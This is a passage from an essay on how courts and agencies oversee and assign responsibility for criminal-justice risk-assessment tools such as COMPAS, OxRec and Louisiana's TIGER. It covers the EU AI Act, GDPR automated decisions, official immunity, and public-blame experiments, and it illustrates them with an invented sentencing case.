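The court expected officials to revise the list as new research appeared. None of the cautions includes guidance on how far a judge should adjust a particular score, which may be why they didn't change lay people's bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

The experiment tested how the warnings affect people who read them. It did not test whether Wisconsin's reports contain the warnings or whether judges follow the limits, and the ruling does not provide for monitoring of either. A lawyer can easily spot a missing warning but would find it much harder to prove that a judge gave a score too much weight.

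### "The same sentence" without the score

When Loomis challenged his sentence, Judge Horne said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and that he had used the scores only to corroborate what the other facts already suggested. The supreme court accepted this because he had discussed those facts at the original hearing, and it concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

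The judge may well have been right that the score did not change the sentence, but nobody could check, because an appeals court can't rerun the hearing without the score. His account is weak evidence even if it is sincere, because people can shift their judgment towards a number without noticing. He also gave it after learning that the sentence might be overturned because of the score.

Asking whether other reasons support the sentence doesn't help much either. Suppose a judge would have given someone five years without the score, and gives six after seeing it. The crime and the criminal record could justify either sentence, so an appeals court that looks for independent support will uphold the six-year sentence. Defendants with high risk scores will nearly always have such facts against them, because a long record and earlier failures on supervision also tend to raise the score.

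Over-reliance on a score is also hard to prove, because a defendant in Wisconsin has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason to say less about the score, which would make over-reliance even harder to detect.

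Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they considered. This would at least show whether a judge understood the tool, but it would still be the judge's own account. A provisional sentence, written before the judge opened the COMPAS report, would be better evidence of how much the score affected the final sentence.

### Later American cases

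The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. That same month, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the trial court should have let a man on probation see the details of his risk assessment, not just a summary. This right is narrower than the one Loomis wanted, but it may be more useful, since a defendant can more easily prove that an answer on a form is wrong than that a score influenced the judge.

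In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether using a risk tool at sentencing violated due process, because the defendant had not raised the point before the sentencing judge. Defence lawyers who want a ruling on a score therefore need to object at the hearing, when they may know very little about how the tool works.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Wisconsin's rule covers how a judge uses a score, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers how the tool is designed. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such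 a system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

An official covered by these rules would need to know when a tool is likely to be wrong and be free to depart from it. VioGén's one-way override would fit them poorly if the system counts as AI. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since learning about it only partly helped Skitka's students.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that help law enforcement assess whether someone will offend or reoffend, and tools that help courts interpret facts or apply the law. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, argues that predictive tools for criminal courts clearly belong on it. She also points out that the separate duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use applies at every level of risk.

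The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as criminal risk assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Public authorities have longer to comply for tools they already use. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch probation service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the duties for OxRec. But the extra time is meant for systems whose design stays much the same, so the duties might apply sooner if the service removes the questions about income and neighbourhood and estimates a new formula before bringing OxRec back.

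Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with it, but the Inspectorate examined whether the service had prepared for it. The service had not, because it did not think that OxRec was AI. The duty to train staff already applied at the time of the report, and the Inspectorate found that officers had not learned enough about OxRec to tell when its results were less reliable.

The Act already bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The Inspectorate thought that OxRec fitted this description at first sight but escaped the ban because officers also base their final assessment on other information. That defence would fail if officers simply copied the score, so OxRec's legality depends partly on how they use it.

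### Is a simple formula AI?

The probation service argued that OxRec isn't AI because it does not keep learning while officers use it. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"), Johannes Bijlsma and three other Dutch academics reject this argument, as the Inspectorate had. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after its release but doesn't have to, and most machine learning systems in use don't.

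The definition does require that a system can "infer" how to produce an output from its input, and whether OxRec can do this is a harder question. The Inspectorate says it can, because OxRec's developers used a regression method from the 1970s to fit the formula to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The data determined the weight of each fact, much as in machine learning.

Bijlsma and his colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They doubt that this exclusion covers OxRec, which combines many factors in a way that no rule of thumb could match.

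The second objection, which they take more seriously, is that people chose the factors in OxRec and how to combine them, and the computer only worked out the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can also learn from the data that, say, young people with many convictions form a distinct group. But the same objection would exclude naive Bayes, a simple and common spam-filtering method that computer scientists usually call machine learning. Whether a method counts as statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on who is using it and why. OxRec is meant to predict, which brings it closer to the Act's definition.

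They see a problem with either answer. A broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics, covering formulas that predict heart disease or which students will drop out. A narrow reading could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison, although the Act lists that use as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but aren't binding, so the EU Court of Justice will have to decide.

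The Inspectorate's own distinction is also hard to defend. It held that three tools for sexual offenders are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and his colleagues reply that these tools are also based on statistical research, and that the exception for rules made by people seems to be meant for things like sorting a database. They add that a form filled in on paper can't be AI, because the definition requires a machine. An agency could therefore take a formula fitted by computer, round the weights to whole points and print it on a card. Officials would get almost the same scores and be just as tempted to defer to them, but the Act's protections might not apply.

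### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law applies whether or not a formula counts as AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score. The case began when a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted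 as a decision, the applicant could have asked only the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling doesn't apply directly to criminal courts. Police and other criminal justice authorities mostly fall under a separate EU directive when they handle data about crime. That directive has a similar restriction on solely automated decisions, but the court wasn't interpreting it. If courts interpret that restriction the same way, a signature on a probation report would not be enough to show that a person had made the decision.

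It is also unclear how a court would decide whether an official draws strongly on a score. The Dutch officers' high rate of agreement with OxRec wouldn't be enough to show that they did, since some of their judgements would have matched the score anyway.

The Dutch data protection authority, as quoted in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, considers human intervention "meaningful" only if the person can judge whether the result is right in the particular case. That requires knowing how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. A probation officer would therefore need to see which answers had raised a score, compare them with the file, and be willing to reach a different conclusion. OxRec's screen and the officers' training both made this harder. The Inspectorate saw "risks" to meaningful intervention but did not conclude that such intervention was absent.

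The Inspectorate's examination of the service is the closest any of these rules has come to a test of compliance, and it was much better at checking paperwork than at checking how officers made their judgements. The GDPR requires a written assessment of the privacy risks of profiling tools. The Inspectorate found that the service had none for any of its four risk tools, and that a broader assessment of the service's advisory work did not mention algorithms. On human intervention, the Inspectorate acknowledged that its evidence could not show whether officers would have judged anyone differently without OxRec.

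### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana's 2024 law keeps prisoners with moderate or high TIGER risk scores from reaching the parole board, so the board can't decide how much weight to give the score in their cases. ProPublica reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have such scores, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told its reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

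Before this law, board members could question a prisoner's score. At Alonzo Allen's successful hearing, board member Alvin Roche' Jr. asked whether the tool might be wrong about Allen. A low score could also help a prisoner. LSU, the university that helped develop TIGER, says a low score was part of the reason Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years. Some board members already refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, and the law made this compulsory for the whole board.

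The law leaves board members no choice in how they use a score. The important work now falls to the staff who enter a prisoner's history, because a mistake there can end the case. Compliance is nearly automatic, so a more useful audit would check how many of the excluded prisoners had errors in their records.

A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, found that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that led to parole fell from 48 per cent to about 26 per cent. At the earlier rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so the fall in hearings explains only part of the drop. New members and the requirement for a unanimous vote probably contributed to the lower approval rate.

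It is unknown how much TIGER contributed to the fall in hearings. The same law also requires a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and the risk rule applied only from August 2024, seven months into Landry's term. The board's director, Francis Abbott, says reforms in 2017 had already led to the release of many people with easier cases.

Louisiana doesn't apply the risk rule to everyone. When the board held hearings to parole prisoners for deportation, it did not have to require a low score, according to ProPublica. Abbott said that such parole differs fundamentally from releasing someone into the community. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent crime in the state, but it also means that a prisoner's immigration status can determine whether his score matters.

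A rule like Louisiana's might well be illegal in the EU. LSU's researchers have used logistic regression to develop versions of TIGER, so the tool would probably count as AI under the Dutch Inspectorate's reasoning. OxRec avoided the ban on predicting crime solely by profiling because a human also assesses the person. Louisiana could not use that argument, because no human assesses the prisoners its rule excludes.

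A different objection comes from the US Constitution, which forbids states to increase a punishment after the crime. The law professor Sonja Starr told ProPublica that Louisiana appears to have done this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. Calvin Alexander had a parole hearing scheduled and lost it because of a score he could do nothing to lower, which counts against a possible reply from the state that nobody was ever guaranteed parole.

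## Who answers for a decision that rested on a model

In this invented case, a county buys software that copies court records into a risk assessment tool. The software wrongly counts some dismissed charges as convictions. Marcus has pleaded guilty to burglary, and because of this error his score is "high" when it should have been "medium". The probation officer has the dismissal order on file but doesn't compare it with the score sheet, and includes the score in the background report, as state law requires. The judge would have given Marcus one year in jail, but after reading the report she gives him two.

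Five parties contributed to the extra year, and Marcus would struggle to get damages from any of them:

| | What they knew or could have found out | What they controlled | Liability for damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing would have revealed the fault | The software | Unclear |
| County agency | A check of past scores would have revealed it | Choice of tool, training, monitoring | Only if its own policy or custom violated his rights |
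| Probation officer | The dismissal order was on file | The report | Immune |
| Judge | Had the report, but perhaps not the order | The sentence | Immune |
| Legislature | Knew that tools make mistakes | Whether reports must include a score | Immune |

Judges who act within their authority have absolute immunity from damages. Judge Roney cited this rule in *Hughes v. Chesser* (1984), where a prisoner claimed that a probation officer had falsified facts in a background report on him. The officer was immune too. An honest mistake like the one in Marcus's report would be at least as well protected from a lawsuit.

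American courts grant this immunity based on the work an official was doing, as an opinion in Prison Legal News' *Probation Officers Entitled to Absolute Immunity When Performing Court Function* explains. Prosecutors have it for work closely tied to court proceedings, so Marcus couldn't sue a prosecutor for citing his score at the sentencing hearing. Police have weaker protection when they investigate. That may be why Angela Lipps sued a detective and the city of Fargo but not the prosecutor who reviewed her case.

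Parole officers may not have this immunity for conduct unrelated to granting, denying or revoking parole, according to the Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Chapter 6.5 Judicial Immunity*. An officer who used a wrong score to decide how strictly to supervise someone might therefore be easier to sue than one who included such a score in a court report.

In *Crosby-Bey v. Jansson* (1984), the court justified probation officers' immunity partly because a defendant can review the report with a lawyer and tell the judge about mistakes. That reasoning holds for Marcus if the score sheet lists his convictions, because he would recognise the dismissed charge among them. It is much weaker if the sheet shows only the word "high", or if the mistake is in a secret formula.

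The developer has no such immunity, but the best-known lawsuit against one failed. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA after a man whom a New Jersey court had released allegedly murdered her son. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020) wrote for a federal appeals court that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. She also thought strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech concerns, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Her opinion isn't binding precedent, and it doesn't settle whether a county could sue a vendor for breach of contract. A coding fault in commercial software may look more like a defective product than a published points table does.

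The lower court in the Rodgers case had said that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision", according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) from Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder. Attributing the decision to the judge helps the developer but not Marcus, who can't sue the judge. He can appeal or ask for a new sentence, though he may have served much of the extra year before a court hears him.

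### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that neither can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine, such as a neural network, does, because nobody can fully predict its behaviour. On Matthias's account, society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

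The software in Marcus's case did the same wrong thing every time, and anyone who tested it could have found the error, so his case is not a gap of this kind. Most tools that courts use are fixed formulas, so Matthias's argument applies to few of them. If nobody pays Marcus, it is mainly because courts and legislatures chose to protect officials from lawsuits.

The number of people involved is a more relevant difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility becomes harder to assign as tasks are divided among more people and machines. Each of the five parties can truthfully point to someone else's mistake, but that doesn't excuse their own, because Marcus might have left jail after a year if any one of them had acted differently.

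Some philosophers reply to Matthias that designers and users should take responsibility for the systems they build and deploy. On this view, people can be blamed for neglecting a duty to test a tool, train its users or monitor its results, even if they couldn't have predicted a particular output. These duties need not take much work. If the fault affects one report in 100 and the county checks 300 randomly chosen scores against the files, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong score (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

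This reply covers Marcus's case well, but it doesn't cover harm that is nobody's fault. Even a carefully tested tool will give high scores to some people who would never have reoffended. Whoever set the cut-off should have to defend it, but they haven't necessarily been careless. Such cases call for a separate decision about compensation, as when a patient has a bad reaction to a properly tested drug.

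### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the system and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error". But managers had known for weeks before the accident about problems with the pipe whose blockage started it, and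 had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes the early coverage for treating their actions in isolation from the managers, designers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do.

Dutch probation officers risked the same treatment, because they entered correct facts into a swapped formula that they could not check. Marcus's officer had more control, since the dismissal order was in the file. How much blame the officer deserves depends on whether the county gave the officer time to read the file and explained what the software imports. Elish's idea fits the judge poorly, because she had full power over the sentence and could have asked why the score was high.

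### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking that human oversight rules require, so the rules make faulty tools look safe and shift blame to the officials who use them.

He argues that the first failure happens because overseeing the tool is harder than the job it took over. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to decide when its predictions are wrong. Experiments suggest that people often override the tool in the wrong cases, and that explanations can make them trust wrong advice more.

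Green's example of the second failure is the Austrian employment service, which praised an algorithm as objective and precise but called it merely a "second opinion" when the public objected. An agency that does this can take credit for the tool when things go well and blame its staff when they don't.

Something similar happened in Detroit after a wrong facial recognition match led police to arrest an innocent Black man. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commander. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators. With an error rate like that, the detective seems at fault for not finding better evidence, and the chief for letting officers use the system without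 making sure they found it.

The evidence supports only part of Green's first claim. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and Dane County's commissioners imposed fewer needless cash bails than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations.

Green's explanation also applies better to errors in a model's formula than to errors in its inputs. An officer doesn't need to predict crime better than the software to notice that a dismissed charge was entered as a conviction. Human oversight is therefore a reasonable safeguard against wrong inputs, if officials have the file and the time to read it, but not against a wrong formula like OxRec's.

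Green also argues that even perfect oversight would let agencies defend tools that should not exist, and would draw attention away from the leaders who adopted them. The Dutch case offers some support, since the Inspectorate thought the EU's ban on profiling didn't cover OxRec because officers also made their own assessment. But Green gives examples and doesn't measure how often this happens, and nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

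### Making agencies justify a tool first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether anyone should use such a tool. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, as shown by public tests of its accuracy and fairness. A trustworthy tool could largely automate a decision that follows fixed rules. Sentencing needs a lot of discretion, so a tool would have a role there only if research showed that it improved judges' decisions.

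The agency would also have to test people and the tool together, first with lay participants and then with the officials who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officials responded to the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

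Testing a tool seems more valuable than getting public approval for it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission heard much public testimony and removed the score from judges' forms in response, but judges ignored the resulting tool. A pilot with 20 judges might have shown before the launch that they would ignore it. In Louisiana, elected legislators turned a score meant for assigning treatment into a bar on parole.

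A stronger objection is that Green requires evidence that a tool works but not that judges decide well without it. When evidence for a tool is lacking, he would leave the decision to people, who may also be inaccurate and biased. He replies that an agency can reject a tool and still reform its decisions in other ways. Whether his default is safer depends on how good unaided decisions are in that court, which the agency should measure as part of the same report.

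### Whom people blame in experiments

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) tested how the public assigns responsibility for bail decisions. In one experiment, 200 Americans each read about eight real defendants from Broward County. In each case, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or a human adviser. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements about the adviser, such as that it should take the blame or compensate people who were harmed. In a second experiment with 194 people, the AI program or a human judge made the decision alone.

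Participants blamed AI programs and humans to a similar degree. They rated humans at least 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for responsibilities tied to the task itself, such as the authority to decide and the duty to protect defendants' rights. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or AI, should justify its advice or decision.

Participants also assigned more blame when the outcome was release than when it was detention. This fits the earlier account of why judges fear releasing the wrong person more than jailing someone needlessly. But the sample was young and liberal, and the researchers didn't ask how much blame the judge deserved after following the advice.

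Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy studied how people blame a judge in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Their first study pooled two samples totaling about 2,800 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, or followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

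Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm's advice raised blame for the judge by 9 per cent of the scale, and rejecting it raised blame by 6 per cent. The difference between these increases was not significant, and neither following nor rejecting the advice affected whether people would vote for the judge. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, neither effect on blame was significant. Participants in the first study blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

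A judge who follows a lenient score therefore can't count on it for protection. In the follow-up, some people seemed to blame the judge for handing over a decision that was hers to make, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is less reliable. We can learn little about Marcus's case from the studies, because both concerned a wrongful release rather than too long a stay in jail.

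The public also seems to hold developers responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, who put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of harmful AI systems. A simple explanation of the system's decision made no difference unless it revealed discrimination by race or gender, which led people to blame both groups more. These results may not contradict Elish, because her evidence came from real accidents, where officials and companies influenced the story. Participants in these studies faced no such pressure, and the researchers had reminded them that the developers existed.

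People may also move blame onto the person who was harmed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents with generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call. Thirty-six per cent put some of it on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

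None of the scenarios involved a court, but there is a parallel in the argument for officers' immunity. If Marcus is supposed to find mistakes in his report, people may think he is partly to blame for missing one.

### What each remedy would do for Marcus

The main proposals for accountability make different people answer, and they catch different errors:

| Remedy | Who has to answer | Marcus's dismissed charge | A swapped formula |
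|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Officer and judge | Might catch it | Very unlikely to catch it |
| Disclosure to the defence | Officer and agency | Likely to catch it if he sees the inputs | Catches it only with expert help |
| Independent audit | Agency and developer | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Vendor liability | Developer | Encourages testing | Encourages testing |

Many agencies ask officials for a reason only when they override a score. This makes agreement easier and leaves no record of why an official accepted a wrong score. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that imbalance, but officials could write "high risk" every time, much as Kentucky judges could write "flight risk". It would be better to have them list the facts in the file that support the score. To limit the paperwork, a court could require this in one in 20 cases, chosen at random after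 the official has read the file.

Someone also has to read the reasons and be able to act on them. A probation agency can retrain an officer who never opens the file, but it can't retrain a judge, so in a judge's case the reasons would mainly help defence lawyers and appeals courts.

Disclosure works well for mistakes a defendant can recognise, but he needs time and a lawyer. If the county's software fault affects 20 reports a year and the defence catches half of them, 10 people a year still go to court with a wrong score. An audit that finds the fault can protect all 20 from then on, but it may miss an officer's single typing error, which the defendant could spot at once. A county therefore needs both, and the audit should come before the first real case, unlike the Dutch audit, which came more than seven years after officers began using OxRec.

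Making vendors liable for every wrong prediction could do harm. The family of a murder victim has a clear reason to sue over a low score, as Rodgers did, but a person detained on a high score can hardly ever prove that the prediction was wrong. A vendor that feared lawsuits would have a reason to raise its scores. Liability for failing to test the software or for hiding a known fault would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on what a defendant later does.

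Some lawmakers have begun to divide responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their tools. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that does this according to each side's share of the fault, but only in discrimination cases, so it would not cover an ordinary coding error like the one in Marcus's case. Even without a new law, counties can use the purchase contract to require the vendor to test the software, report faults and pay for new sentencing hearings.

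A contract like that would protect the county's budget, but it wouldn't necessarily pay Marcus. Compensation schemes for the wrongly convicted may not help him either, because he did commit the burglary. Even for people who were wrongly convicted, Lima and colleagues noted in 2021 that at least 21 states paid nothing. A state could instead pay anyone who served extra time because of a proven error in a score, without asking who was careless. Officials would keep their immunity. If the money came from the budget of the agency that chose the tool, the agency would also have a reason to test it.
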